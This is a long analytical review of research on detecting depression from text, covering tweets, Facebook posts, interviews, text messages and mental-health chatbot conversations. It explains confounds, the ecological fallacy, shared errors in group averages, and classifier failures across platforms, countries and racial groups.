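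Across the six tests on a different dataset, the symptom model had an average AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for the unconstrained model. Nearly all of this modest gain comes from two of the tests. The unconstrained model's AUC fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 after training on RSDD, so cleaning the data seems to remove some shortcuts, but not all.

These tests can't show whether either model finds depressed people, because all three datasets use proxy labels. The symptom classifiers depended on mental-health forums for most of their useful training data, and without that data their F1 fell by 0.23 on average. They also misclassified ordinary remarks, such as complaints about being unable to concentrate on a film.

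### Better models and more text

One objection to the pessimistic reading of Kelley and colleagues is that LIWC is crude. Their model used only the percentage of words in each category, not how the words fit together. They acknowledge that methods that learn from the text itself might do better, and that Facebook may be more revealing than Twitter.

Recent work with simple features has found similarly weak links. In *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression*, Rutter, Edinger and colleagues (2026) used a program to rate the emotional tone of posts by people aged 50 and over. Among 210 Bluesky users, tone had a correlation of −0.16 with ever having had a depression diagnosis (diagnosed people wrote more negatively). Among 688 Reddit users, its correlation with current symptoms was −0.09, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

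More text per person does improve prediction. When Kelley and colleagues raised the minimum from five days of tweets to 500 words, the variance explained rose from 1.0% to 3.4%, though not smoothly. In the quarter of participants with the most tweets, it was 4.3%. Yates and colleagues saw a larger effect on their proxy labels, where increasing the sample from 400 to 1,500 random posts per person raised F1 from 0.53 to 0.65.

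Language models do much better than word counts, at least on text in which people talk about their lives at length, but the choice of text can inflate their results. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes two interviews with each of 110 people at a university. One covered their life history (education, relationships, health and plans). The other consisted of ten questions about depression symptoms, and the answers determined each person's depression score. Language models then estimated that score from the transcript of one interview or the other.

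GPT-4 Turbo's estimates correlated at 0.90 with the interviewer's score when it read the symptom interview, and at 0.57 when it read the life history. The 0.90 mostly measures whether the model can read answers that the interviewer has already scored. When the team compared the estimates with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that participants had filled in separately, the symptom interview lost its advantage, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.55 for the life history.

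This is the same lesson as in the Twitter study, except that here the label stayed fixed and the text changed. The result is also more encouraging, because the model did nearly as well from a life history as a structured interview about depression, whose score had a correlation of only 0.58 with the PHQ-9. The life-history interview did ask about sleep, eating and mental health, but leaving out any one symptom made little difference. The estimates also tracked anxiety and post-traumatic stress, so they weren't specific to depression.

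Fisher and colleagues' meta-analysis is consistent with this. Average accuracy was 84% for structured clinical interviews and 75% for answers to open-ended questions.

*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) used chatbot conversations and a much larger sample than Li's. The 3,953 participants were users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the researchers' employer, Slingshot AI, and filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation. The team trained a language model to predict the score from the first week of messages and tested it on 422 users it had not seen. Predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.67, with a typical error of about four points on the 27-point scale. The AUC was 0.88 at the usual cut-off of 10.

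| Text | People in the study | Correlation with questionnaire score |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets (Kelley and colleagues) | 1,006 | 0.16 |
| Text messages (cited by Tieleman and colleagues) | 120 | 0.29 |
| Facebook posts (cited by Tieleman and colleagues) | 120 | 0.36 |
| Life-history interviews (Li and colleagues) | 110 | 0.55 |
| Conversations with Ash (Tieleman and colleagues) | 3,953 | 0.67 |

The correlation is higher in settings that give people more reason to talk about how they are. The models also differ, so differences in the text may not explain the whole increase.

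The Ash study avoids the simplest form of the topic confound. Everyone in it had come to a mental-health app, so the model couldn't succeed just by separating people who discuss their mood from people who don't. But users who had just answered nine questions about their symptoms may have repeated their answers in conversation, which would make the test more like Li's symptom interview. The model also read Ash's replies, and Tieleman and colleagues cite research on a widely used set of interviews in which many models got their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted prompts rather than the participant's words.

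The model did badly on users with few symptoms. Of the 29 people in the test with minimal depression, it put only one in the right band and ten at moderate or worse. Tieleman and colleagues blame the training data, in which most users had high scores. Another possible explanation is that people who are doing fairly well still bring their troubles to a mental-health app, and the model scores this as depression. The questionnaire answers may also be wrong. When the team had another language model look for contradictions between the PHQ-9 answers and the transcripts, it found them for a third of the users in the minimal band.

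### When the subject is a symptom

The other main reply is that the subject of a text can itself be evidence of distress. The PHQ-9 includes a question about thoughts of being better off dead, so someone who keeps returning to that subject may be showing a symptom. *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018) found that references to sadness, loneliness and rumination predicted a later record of depression. Its labels came from medical records, so it avoids the circularity in the keyword test. Even in the Twitter study, people who used a "depress" word had somewhat higher depression scores on average, so deleting all posts with such words removes some of the signal as well as a shortcut.

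So a classifier can legitimately use a post's topic if the topic predicts something measured outside the text, and newer models still need that check. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, Gulino and Petrucci (2026) tested a language model against emotion labels on about 6,000 Reddit posts, where its F1 was 0.75. They then ran it on 469,692 comments from four forums and found marked differences in risk between the depression forum and the anxiety forum. Those differences could reflect how people feel or what each forum is for, and labels that come from posts can't show which.

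What people write about also limits what a model can detect. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* tested language models on psychiatric patients' answers to a sentence-completion test and found AUCs of about 0.7. One model flagged a patient as depressed from their answers about themselves, but not from their answers about gender. It missed two other depressed patients even when they were writing about themselves. One was trying to make a good impression, and the other gave superficial answers.

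## Why can a score track a population and still fail for a person?

A classifier that is barely better than guessing about one person can still compare large groups well. It will overrate some people's distress and underrate others', and many of these errors cancel out in an average. But they cancel only if they are unrelated, and the classifier often makes the same error about people who live in the same place or react to the same news.

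### Predicting one patient's diagnosis

*Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, by the psychologist Johannes Eichstaedt and his colleagues, is one of the better individual-level tests because its labels came from medical records. The team approached 11,224 patients in the emergency department of a US city hospital. Of these, 2,903 agreed to share their records and social media, and 1,175 of them managed to log in to Facebook. The records of 176 contained a diagnostic code for depression, and 114 of those patients had written at least 500 words on Facebook before the code first appeared. The team compared each of the 114 with five patients who had no such code, using only posts from before the same date. After one exclusion, the sample was 683 patients.

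A model trained on the words, phrases and topics in the posts had an AUC of 0.69. Demographic data alone gave 0.57, and adding them to the language model didn't improve it. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, an AUC of 0.69 means that sensitivity and specificity can both be about 64% at the same threshold. That threshold would flag 73 of the 114 depressed patients and about 207 of the 569 others.

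Recent posts predicted depression better than older ones. Among 307 patients who had written at least 20 words in each of seven time windows, the AUC was 0.72 when the model used posts from the six months just before diagnosis and 0.62 when it used posts from nine to three months before. Only 56 of the patients were depressed, so each figure could easily be off by 0.08 in either direction.

The paper concludes that the model is about as accurate as screening questionnaires, but two problems weaken this comparison. The questionnaire figures come from another study, of 1,551 elderly adults, while the Facebook patients were 30 years old on average. Both studies also measured accuracy against diagnostic codes, which are a poor benchmark. A code may record only that a patient mentioned having been depressed in the past, and when a questionnaire correctly identifies someone no doctor has diagnosed,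 the result counts as a false alarm. Such errors shrink the measured difference between good and mediocre tests. The PHQ-9 does much better against clinical interviews, but the Facebook study had no interviews to test its model against.

Other results for individuals are similar. *Head versus heart* reports a correlation of 0.31 between depression scores and a language model's predictions from Facebook posts, compared with 0.25 for predictions from age and gender alone. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* cites a study of 1,000 people that found a correlation of 0.39, which still leaves about 85% of the variation between people unexplained.

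### Predicting a county's average

The results look better for whole counties. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared about 1.29 billion tweets by 5.7 million people in 1,208 US counties with 1.73 million responses to a Gallup survey from 2009 to 2015. It used four of the survey's questions, on life satisfaction, happiness, worry and sadness, but none on depression. The researchers trained models on the language of 90% of the counties, predicted the average survey answers in the other 10%, and repeated this until every county had a prediction. The correlation between predicted and actual averages ranged from 0.51 to 0.64, depending on the question.

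*Supplementary Information for Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* reports a best correlation of only 0.26 among 2,321 individuals who answered the same questions and shared their Facebook posts.

The platforms differ and each model was trained for its own task, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. A third result comes closer. The team trained a model on the Facebook posts and life satisfaction of 522 people, then ran it on the counties' tweets. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the counties' average life satisfaction, although it had not been trained on county surveys.

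### How averaging helps

An invented example shows why this can happen. Let *T* be a person's true level of symptoms and *S* the classifier's score, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then

S = rT + e

where *r* is the correlation between score and symptoms and *e* is the error, with a variance of 1 − r². Take r = 0.16, the correlation that Kelley and colleagues found on Twitter. The error then makes up 97.4% of the variance in scores.

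Now sort people into groups of *n* and average. If the errors are independent, the variance of a group's average error is (1 − r²)/n, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The variance of average symptoms doesn't shrink to zero if some groups really are worse off than others. Suppose that 2% of the variance in symptoms lies between groups. The variance of the groups' average symptoms is then V = 0.02 + 0.98/n, and the correlation between average score and average symptoms is

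√[ r²V / (r²V + (1 − r²)/n) ]

| People per group | Correlation between average score and average symptoms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 |

In every row, the classifier is equally bad at judging individuals. Even when it can rank groups of 10,000 almost perfectly, it explains less than 3% of the variation between people.

These figures are illustrative and depend on the example's assumptions. The 2% is a guess, and the correlations would be lower if the groups were more alike. The example also assumes that the symptoms and scores come from the same people, but Gallup's respondents and the Twitter users were mostly different people in the same counties. The assumption that errors are independent is the most likely to be wrong.

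### Errors that people share

If people in one region use a word that the classifier wrongly treats as a sign of distress, it will overestimate their distress, and averaging over more of them won't remove that error. If a share *c* of the error variance lies between groups, the variance of a group's average error is (1 − r²)[c + (1 − c)/n], where *n* is the number of people averaged and 1 − r² is the total error variance. As *n* grows, this falls toward (1 − r²)c, not zero.

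The table below shows what this does to groups of 10,000. Its last column shows how closely the two sets of average scores would agree if someone drew two separate samples of 10,000 people from every group.

| Share of error variance between groups | Correlation of average score with average symptoms | Correlation between the two samples' average scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.1% | 0.57 | 0.94 |
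| 2% | 0.16 | 0.995 |

Even a small amount of error shared within groups limits how well group averages track symptoms. If 0.1% of the error is shared, the group-level correlation with symptoms can't rise above 0.59, however many people each group contains. If 2% is shared, the errors cluster by group exactly as much as the symptoms do, so averaging doesn't improve the correlation. Tests on individuals wouldn't reveal this effect, because the individual correlation is 0.16 in all three rows.

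The values in the last column move in the opposite direction because shared error is a stable difference between groups, which makes the scores more repeatable but less accurate. A researcher who checked only whether the results were reproducible would prefer the worst of the three classifiers.

Jaidka and colleagues trained their own models and also tested simpler methods, including LIWC's list of positive-emotion words. Counties where people used more of these words had *lower* life satisfaction, with a correlation of −0.21. The correlation was −0.27 for another word list, which scores common words by how happy online raters found them.

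Much of the problem came from "lol", "love" and "good", which made up about a quarter of the positive-emotion words that LIWC counted. People write "lol" when they are flirting, being sarcastic or softening a remark, as well as when they are amused. Counties where people used the three words more often tended to be poorer and less happy. When the team dropped them from LIWC's list, the list's correlation with happiness rose from −0.13 to 0.13. Removing those three words and 12 pronouns from the other list raised its correlation from −0.07 to 0.16. Both correlations were then positive, as they should be, but still weak.

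In the supplementary analyses, these words were misleading in comparisons between counties but not between individual Facebook users. The team attributes the error to differences in culture and income. For example, the correlation between use of "love" and county happiness shrank from −0.23 to −0.05 after they controlled for income and education. The misleading positive words were more common in the South and Southeast, so a map of happiness based on LIWC would partly have shown regional differences in English usage.

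Errors can also be shared across time. *Towards Well-Being Measurement with Social Media Across Space, Time and Cultures* (Kjell, Giorgi and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook research in which people used more negative-emotion words at times when they reported higher life satisfaction. The correlation was 0.13 across days, 0.37 across weeks and 0.72 across months. Random errors would have pulled the correlation towards zero at every scale. Here, averaging over longer periods removed the random noise and made the shared error clearer.

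In Jaidka's comparison, models trained on survey results did better than fixed word lists, since they can learn that a county with a lot of "lol" isn't necessarily a happy one. In the 373 counties with enough data, models trained on tweets from 2012–2013 also predicted well-being in 2015–2016 about as well as models trained on the later tweets. This shows that the older models could still distinguish happier counties from unhappier ones, but not that they would detect a decline in one county's happiness.

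### Weekly estimates of depression and anxiety

Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media*, tried to follow such changes week by week. They used nearly a billion tweets from 2.2 million people in 2019 and 2020. Their program gave each word one weight for depression and another for anxiety, both learned from earlier Facebook data. It then added up the weights to score each user for each week. They dropped words that were much more or less common on Twitter than on Facebook, because these might mean something different there. To estimate a county's average, they gave more weight to users from groups under-represented on Twitter.

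The paper reports a reliability of more than 0.8 for counties with at least 50 users in a week, and about 0.9 for those with at least 200. To calculate this, the team repeatedly split each county's users into two random halves, measured the gap between the halves' average depression scores in standard deviations, and subtracted it from 1. This gap depends mainly on how many people are in each half, so a program that gave each user a random number would be expected to get about 0.77 with 50 users and 0.89 with 200. The test is useful for deciding how many users a county needs, but it provides almost no evidence about what the score measures.

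A second measure compared the differences between counties over a whole year with the noise within them. For counties with at least 50 people, this measure was 0.97 for the Twitter depression score and 0.33 for a Gallup question about sadness. For counties with at least 200 people, it was 0.99 and 0.87. A random score would fail this test, so counties differ consistently in how depressed their tweets look. But dialect could also produce consistent differences, as the last column of the table above shows.

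The better evidence is the comparison with Gallup's weekly survey during the pandemic. At every scale from the nation down to single counties, the Twitter scores tended to rise and fall with the survey answers. The paper gives correlations of 0.34 between depression scores and reported sadness, and 0.67 between anxiety scores and reported worry. It is unclear what these measure, because they are described in the text as correlations between national weekly averages and in a figure caption as correlations across 262 counties. The Twitter scores were also more strongly related than the survey to county statistics on health, income and education. Mangalik and colleagues count this in favour of the scores, but it could equally mean that tweets are good indicators of how rich a county is. In Jaidka's data, the correlation between tweets and an index of income and education was 0.85.

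The team also used two news outlets' lists to pick out 14 weeks of 2020 with major events. On their standardised measure of week-to-week change, depression rose by 23% and anxiety by 16% in those weeks, and both fell slightly in the other 38. People probably did feel worse in many of the 14 weeks, but they were also all tweeting about the same grim news, and a program that adds up word weights can't separate the two effects. This is the topic confound again, except that now it affects everyone in the same week. The survey provides some evidence that mood did change, since Gallup's respondents reported more sadness after the murder of George Floyd, at about the time the Twitter scores went up.

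Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from searches for flu-related words, and for a while it detected outbreaks up to a week before official reports did. But in 2013 its estimates were nearly double the number of cases that health systems recorded. Kjell and colleagues attribute the overestimate to its inability to distinguish people who had symptoms from people who were worried about flu.

In some studies, the emotional tone of online posts has tracked a group's self-reported mood over time. Kjell and colleagues cite an Austrian study in which readers of an online newspaper rated their mood for the previous day. Over 20 days, the average rating correlated at 0.93 with the emotional tone of posts in the newspaper's forums. In a preregistered replication with Austrian tweets, the correlation was 0.63, with a plausible range of 0.26 to 0.84. But 20 days leaves little time for the users or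 their language to change.

Eichstaedt co-wrote the Facebook study, both county studies and Kjell's review, so much of the favourable evidence comes from one network of researchers.

### From counties back to people

A result about counties may not hold for the people in them. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950, using US census data. States with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants themselves were less likely to be literate. Immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

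The county models rely on correlations between word use and average well-being. Jaidka and colleagues found, for example, that "taxes" and "mortgages" were more common in counties with high well-being, presumably because people there were more likely to own homes and have good incomes. These words can therefore help estimate a county's average. But if a company ran the same model on one user's messages, the model might rate someone who was about to lose their house as contented.

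The fallacy can appear in a paper's wording. Mayor and Bietti analysed about 30 million tweets grouped by county in *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities* and concluded that "ethnic minority individuals" showed more signs of depression. County averages can't establish this, because higher rates of depressive language in counties with large minority populations could come from minority residents, their neighbours or both.

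The best-known dispute over county-level predictions concerns a 2015 study by Eichstaedt and colleagues, which reported that tweets could predict a county's death rate from heart disease. Across 1,347 counties, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.42. Brock (2018), in *Are tweets a goldmine for psychologists or just a lot of noise?*, reports that the model outperformed others based on race, income, education, smoking and obesity. Counties with more angry and hostile language in their tweets had more deaths. Some newspapers told readers that angry tweeting could damage their hearts, though the 2015 paper had pointed out that the tweets did not come from the people who were dying. In *a twitter eclipse of the heart*, Eichstaedt told The Pennsylvania Gazette that such methods "can't tell you who will die from heart disease".

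In a 2018 critique, Nick Brown and James Coyne argued that the data were too noisy to support the paper's claims. A few prolific users can dominate the tweets of a small county, and death certificates often give a cause that no autopsy has confirmed. They also tried the method on suicide, reasoning that if the tweets measured a community's psychological state, the link should be even stronger than with heart disease. Instead, counties with more suicides had fewer angry and negative tweets, and more tweets about love, nature and friendship.

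Eichstaedt's team replied that the model had again predicted better than demographic measures on a larger and newer set of tweets. Noise in the data would make such prediction harder, so it can't explain the model's success. In his *Response to Rebuttal Letter*, a signed review of the critique, Eichstaedt complained that Brown and Coyne had by then reproduced the predictive model but mentioned it only in a footnote. He also argued that suicide is a poor measure of a county's mental health. Suicide rates are higher in rural and high-altitude counties, and most of the correlations with language disappeared once his team controlled for both. Surveys of how many "mentally unhealthy days" people had correlated with the tweets in the expected direction. The journal's editor also wanted Brown and Coyne to address such confounding factors. The available results did not support the critique's conclusions,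 according to an early decision in PeerJ's *Review History*.

Tweets do seem to predict a county's rate of heart disease, as Eichstaedt claims, but Brown and Coyne are right that this doesn't show why. Brock reports that Eichstaedt considers it an open question whether the tweets reflect heart disease in particular or something that goes with most illnesses.

Controlling for altitude and rural population removed most of the correlations with suicide that were in the wrong direction, but left little relationship of any kind. So a regional score can agree with surveys of poor mental health and still be of little use for finding the places where the most people die by suicide.

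### Trends in chatbot distress

A company with a chatbot can run a distress classifier on every conversation and plot the average score, or the share of users flagged, each week. With millions of users, random errors nearly cancel out, so the plotted line will look very precise. Nearly all the remaining error comes from mistakes the classifier makes in the same direction for many users, which averaging doesn't remove.

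Some classifier errors don't affect the trend. If the classifier always overrates distress in users who write in a certain dialect, and their share of the user base stays the same, the error raises every week's average by the same amount. Errors that change over time do distort the trend, and a company can cause these itself.

The share of users a classifier flags can change because the chatbot attracts different users. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million weekly users and the classifier flags 1% of them. The company then launches a homework tool, and 5 million students join, of whom the classifier flags 0.4%. The overall share falls from 1% to 0.8%. The company could report that distress had fallen by a fifth, although nobody felt any better.

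A new model can change how existing users write. If it asks more follow-up questions, people may say more about themselves, including distress they also felt under the old model but didn't mention. The share of flagged users then rises, even if they feel no worse than before. A curt model could lower that share because people stop confiding in it. Product launches can also change what users write about. A new journaling feature would invite them to describe their feelings, while a coding assistant would add many error messages to the logs.

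News events can also cause errors across many users at once. After a celebrity's suicide, many users may ask about it on the same day. Some will be badly affected and others only curious, and a spike in the average score doesn't show how many users are in each group.

The social-media research suggests some partial remedies. One is to average each person's messages before averaging across people, so that a few heavy users don't dominate. Kjell and colleagues cite a comparison across 27 health measures in which this raised the average correlation from 0.59 to 0.63. A company can also weight its users to keep the mix of ages and countries constant, or follow the same users over time. Kjell and colleagues expect this last approach to give the most stable estimates, because most other methods draw a new sample in every period. Following the same users would solve the homework problem, since the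 students would not be in the original group, but it wouldn't help with a new model that changes how everyone writes.

To test whether a new model changed the average score, a company could keep the old model running for a randomly chosen share of users for a few weeks. If average scores differ between the two groups, the model is the cause, because the news and the mix of users are the same for both. The company still wouldn't know whether the new model had changed how people felt or only what they wrote.

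Telling a change in users from a change in their language takes a measurement from outside the conversations, as it did for the counties. The company could ask a random sample of users to fill in a short questionnaire every month. With 5,000 answers, the average would be accurate to within about 0.03 standard deviations if the people who answer are similar to those who don't. If the questionnaire average stays flat while the classifier's average jumps, the language has probably changed more than the users have. Even a trend that passes this check shows only the direction of change, because the share of users flagged has to be corrected for the classifier's errors before it can be used as an estimate of the share in distress.

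## Does a model trained on public posts work on private text and on other people?

Most depression classifiers in the research were trained on public posts in English. Cao and colleagues reviewed 47 studies. About 90% used English-language posts, mostly from the US and Europe, and only eight combined data from several platforms, according to Northeastern Global News' *Key biases in AI models used for detecting depression on social media*. Chatbot users write in private, in many languages and countries.

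Researchers call a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it later reads a distribution shift. Write *x* for a text and *y* for whether its writer is in distress. The training data then follow some joint distribution P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x), and either factor can change:

- P(x) is the mix of texts. People may send their friends more dinner plans and fewer reflections on their lives. The classifier's rules may still hold, but more of the texts will be unlike anything it learned from or give it little to go on.
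- P(y | x) is how likely distress is, given the text. "I can't do this any more" is often a sign of distress on a depression forum. Halfway through a calculus assignment, it is usually about calculus. A classifier trained on the forum will get this wrong, and more forum data won't help.

The overall share of distressed writers can change too, which mainly affects how many flags are correct.

Few studies change only one thing at a time. When Ernala and colleagues tested on patients, for instance, they switched both from Twitter to Facebook and from proxy labels to diagnoses. The most useful studies compare the same people in different settings.

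### From public posts to private messages

Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2023), in *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization*, tested two depression models on the Facebook status updates and text messages of 120 American adults. The participants shared their updates, filled in the PHQ-9 and installed an Android app that collected their text messages. Both models had been trained on other people's Facebook posts. One used counts of words and topics, and the other used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text.

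| Model | Correlation with PHQ-9, Facebook posts | Correlation with PHQ-9, text messages |
|---|---|---|
| Words and topics | 0.36 (0.19 to 0.51) | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.45) |
| Embeddings | 0.25 (0.07 to 0.41) | 0.08 (−0.10 to 0.26) |

(The ranges in brackets show where the true correlation could plausibly lie, given 120 participants.)

Neither drop was statistically significant, which only means that the data are compatible with no difference. They may be equally compatible with a large difference, although the paper's title treats the result as evidence that the models generalise.

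The size of the possible change depends on how closely a person's two scores agree. The paper doesn't report this, but if their correlation is assumed to be 0.5, the true change in the word-based model's correlation could be anything from a gain of 0.10 to a loss of 0.24. For the embedding model, it could be anything from almost no change to a loss of 0.35, which would eliminate the signal. If moving to text messages halved the word-based model's correlation, from 0.36 to 0.18, a study of this size would fail to detect the change almost half the time.

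To show that a model works equally well on public and private text, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a drop in performance they could accept, say 0.1, and then show that the plausible range for the drop excludes anything larger. That would probably take at least several hundred people.

The same 120 people were enough to show that the stronger models, which predicted age and gender, did significantly worse on text messages than on Facebook. The correlation between predicted and actual age fell from 0.68 to 0.45, and accuracy for gender fell from 91% to 80%. So the change of setting matters for some predictions, and depression may differ only because it is harder to measure.

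Some of the loss may come from having less text, since the median participant contributed 12,800 words from Facebook and 3,607 from text messages. But people also wrote differently. On Facebook they wrote more about leisure and used more words such as "love" and "happy". In text messages they confirmed plans and used more words such as "ok", "thanks" and "you". Contractions such as "i'm" and "haven't" influenced the depression scores more for text messages, while "family", "sick" and "anniversary" influenced them more for Facebook posts.

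If casual contractions shift everyone's score by the same amount, a threshold chosen on Facebook posts will flag too many people or too few. The correlation can't reveal this error because the shift doesn't change it.

Liu and colleagues also trained new models on the 120 participants. Oddly, the predictions of a model trained on text messages had a correlation of 0.32 with PHQ-9 scores when tested on Facebook posts, but only 0.09 on text messages. When they trained and tested a model on the same kind of text, they left each person out of the training data in turn. They apparently didn't do this when they tested across the two kinds, so those models may have done well partly by matching the writing habits of people whose PHQ-9 scores were in the training data.

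*Screening for Depression with Retrospectively Harvested Private versus Public Text* (Tlachac, 2020) found that private text messages predicted PHQ-9 results better than public tweets. Tlachac collected both from volunteers through a phone app, computed 245 features and trained models on them. The last 14 days of messages worked better than longer periods, which fits the PHQ-9's two-week window. Tlachac's later summary, *Depression Screening with Text Messages*, reports an F1 of 0.81 for text messages. Flagging everyone as depressed would give 0.67 if the depressed and healthy groups were the same size.

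Few of Tlachac's participants shared both texts and tweets, so the comparison is mostly between different people. Tlachac also compared text messages with Twitter, where other studies have found a weak signal, while Liu and colleagues compared them with Facebook. Tlachac trained the model on the same kind of text it would later classify, so the result is evidence that private messages contain a signal, but it doesn't show that a model trained on public posts will detect it.

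In *Hashtag Healthcare*, Shickel, Heesacker and colleagues (2017) adapted a model trained on tweets to private therapy journals. They trained a neural network first on 1.6 million tweets, which a program had labelled positive or negative by their emoticons, and then on 3,872 responses from the logs of people using an online therapy service. Psychology graduates had labelled each response as positive, negative, both or neither ("I don't do well at parties, I'm not interesting" is negative). The network had an average F1 of 0.68 across the four labels, compared with 0.60 for the same type of network trained without the tweets and 0.61 for a simple word-based model.

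The experiment supports using tweets as a starting point when private text is scarce. It does not establish the paper's broader conclusion that the gap between public and private self-expression is small. The team never ran the tweet model on the journals without retraining it, and the labels describe the tone of a response rather than whether its writer is depressed.

### From one platform to another

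In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) transferred depression classifiers between several social-media platforms and found a "substantial loss" of performance. They also identified confounding factors that can lead researchers to overestimate how well a model works. The size of the loss varies a lot, even between the Reddit datasets that Nguyen and colleagues used.

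In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) report one of the larger drops in performance across platforms. They trained four small language models on 35,556 posts labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress. The models had an AUC of about 0.98 on other posts from the same collection, but only about 0.60 on tweets. On Reddit comments, the AUC was 0.64 to 0.69 for the three models that had not previously been trained mainly on the dataset those comments came from.

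But the labels changed along with the platform. Pall and Yadav converted the emotion labels in the Reddit and Twitter datasets from sadness to depression, fear to anxiety and anger to stress. A post by someone who is sad because their team lost is therefore labeled as depressed, and a model that correctly classifies it as not depressed is marked wrong. The test posts were also much shorter, averaging 14 or 19 words compared with 118. The drop to 0.60 is therefore probably larger than a change of platform alone would cause.

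Pall and Yadav also tried to improve the models' performance on each new platform, using a small labelled sample from it (625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets). Using the samples to rescale the models' scores cut the calibration error by 88%. A classifier is well calibrated if about 70% of the texts to which it gives a probability of 70% really are cases. AUC stayed almost the same, because it depends on which texts score higher than others, and rescaling barely changes that. When they used the same samples to train the models further, AUC rose by 0.22 on average. Some of that gain must come from learning the new labels, but the result suggests that even a few hundred examples from the new setting can be valuable.

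Performance drops on a new platform even with better labels. *Cross-Platform Detection of Psychiatric Hospitalization via Social Media Data* (Nguyen 2022, not the Nguyen who built the symptom classifiers) used medical records for 141 patients with schizophrenia and related disorders, and clinically screened healthy controls. The models had to distinguish patients' posts from the six months before a hospital admission from those of controls. Average F1 was 0.72 when the training and test data came from the same platform. It was 0.43 when they came from different platforms, lower than the average of about 0.47 that flagging everyone would have achieved in those tests.

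These figures are rough because only seven of the patients had usable Twitter data. Still, many participants had shared data from more than one platform, so they appeared in both the training and the test data. This overlap should have made the cross-platform tests easier, but it didn't help, partly because people's data from one platform looked more like other people's data from that platform than like their own data from another.

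### Twitter users in seven countries

In *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether depression classifiers trained on Twitter data work on Twitter users in other countries. They trained a simple word-based model and a language model called MentalLongformer on two existing datasets, one of which was the 2015 collection whose users Harrigian and Dredze later followed up. They tested the models on 267 users in seven countries whose statements about being depressed looked genuine to human raters, and 264 controls from the same countries.

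| Model and training data | F1 on the original dataset | F1 in the US, UK and Australia | F1 in India, Nigeria, the Philippines and South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based, 2015 data | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Word-based, 2017 data | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| MentalLongformer, 2015 data | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| MentalLongformer, 2017 data | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Every model did worse in the new test, and worse still in the four countries on the right. The original datasets relied on statements of a diagnosis, while the new one used phrases such as "I'm depressed", so the difference in labels could explain part of the overall drop.

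The model in the last row found 90% of the depressed users in the US, UK and Australia, but its F1 of 0.68 implies that only about 55% of the users it flagged were depressed. If each region had about as many controls as depressed users, the model also flagged roughly three quarters of the controls in those countries. In the other four countries, it flagged 48% of the depressed users and, under the same assumption, about a quarter of the controls. It therefore distinguished the two groups poorly in both regions, and no worse in the other four countries. The main difference is how readily it flagged people, which a separate threshold for each region might correct.

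That wouldn't fix the models trained on the 2015 data, which found only 17% of depressed users in the four countries and were worse at distinguishing them from other users there. Ali and colleagues point to differences in everyday language. For example, "God" was among the most common words of Nigerian and Indian users, and some users in Nigeria and the Philippines mixed English with other languages. The results for individual countries are very uncertain, since the test included only 15 depressed users from Nigeria and 19 from India.

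### Black and White Americans on Facebook

Training on the group that a model predicted poorly for did not close the gap between groups in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024). The team recruited 868 Americans, half of them Black and half White, with similar ages and genders in each group. All participants filled in the PHQ-9 and shared their Facebook status updates. The team trained one model on each group, then tested both models on people from each group who were not in the training data. The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores for the models that used words and topics.

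| Trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

At a correlation of 0.39, the model ranks the more depressed of two people higher about 63 times in 100, compared with about 54 times at 0.13. With 434 people in each group, a gap this wide is very unlikely to be chance. BERT embeddings gave the same pattern with slightly lower correlations.

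The familiar signs of depression were also missing from Black participants' language. White participants with higher PHQ-9 scores used "I", "me" and "my" more. Black participants used these words more than White participants overall, but their use did not increase with depression. Five topics about negative emotion, including worthlessness, self-criticism and despair, were related to depression only among White participants.

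Rai and colleagues offer several explanations, none of which they tested. Depression may not show in the language of Black Americans, or it may show in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as other types of words, tone of voice or speed of speech. They suggest that the pronoun finding may reflect a cultural difference in how people think of the self, which some psychologists describe as more independent among White Americans and both independent and relational among Black Americans.

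De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the setting may be responsible. Facebook posts are highly public, and people who face prejudice may keep their distress for more private places. De Freitas mentions chatbots as one such place, since people see them as less judgmental. If so, a classifier could do better for Black users in private conversations than on Facebook. The idea is plausible, but testing it would require private text and questionnaire scores from both groups.

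Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, objects that the team made weak use of BERT by feeding its fixed embeddings into a regression instead of training it for the task. Wang also finds it suspicious that the model trained on Black participants did better on White participants (0.20) than on Black ones (0.13), because models normally do best on the kind of data they were trained on. But the difference could easily be due to chance. It could also arise if White participants' posts contained more detectable signs of depression, since any reasonably good model would then do better on them.

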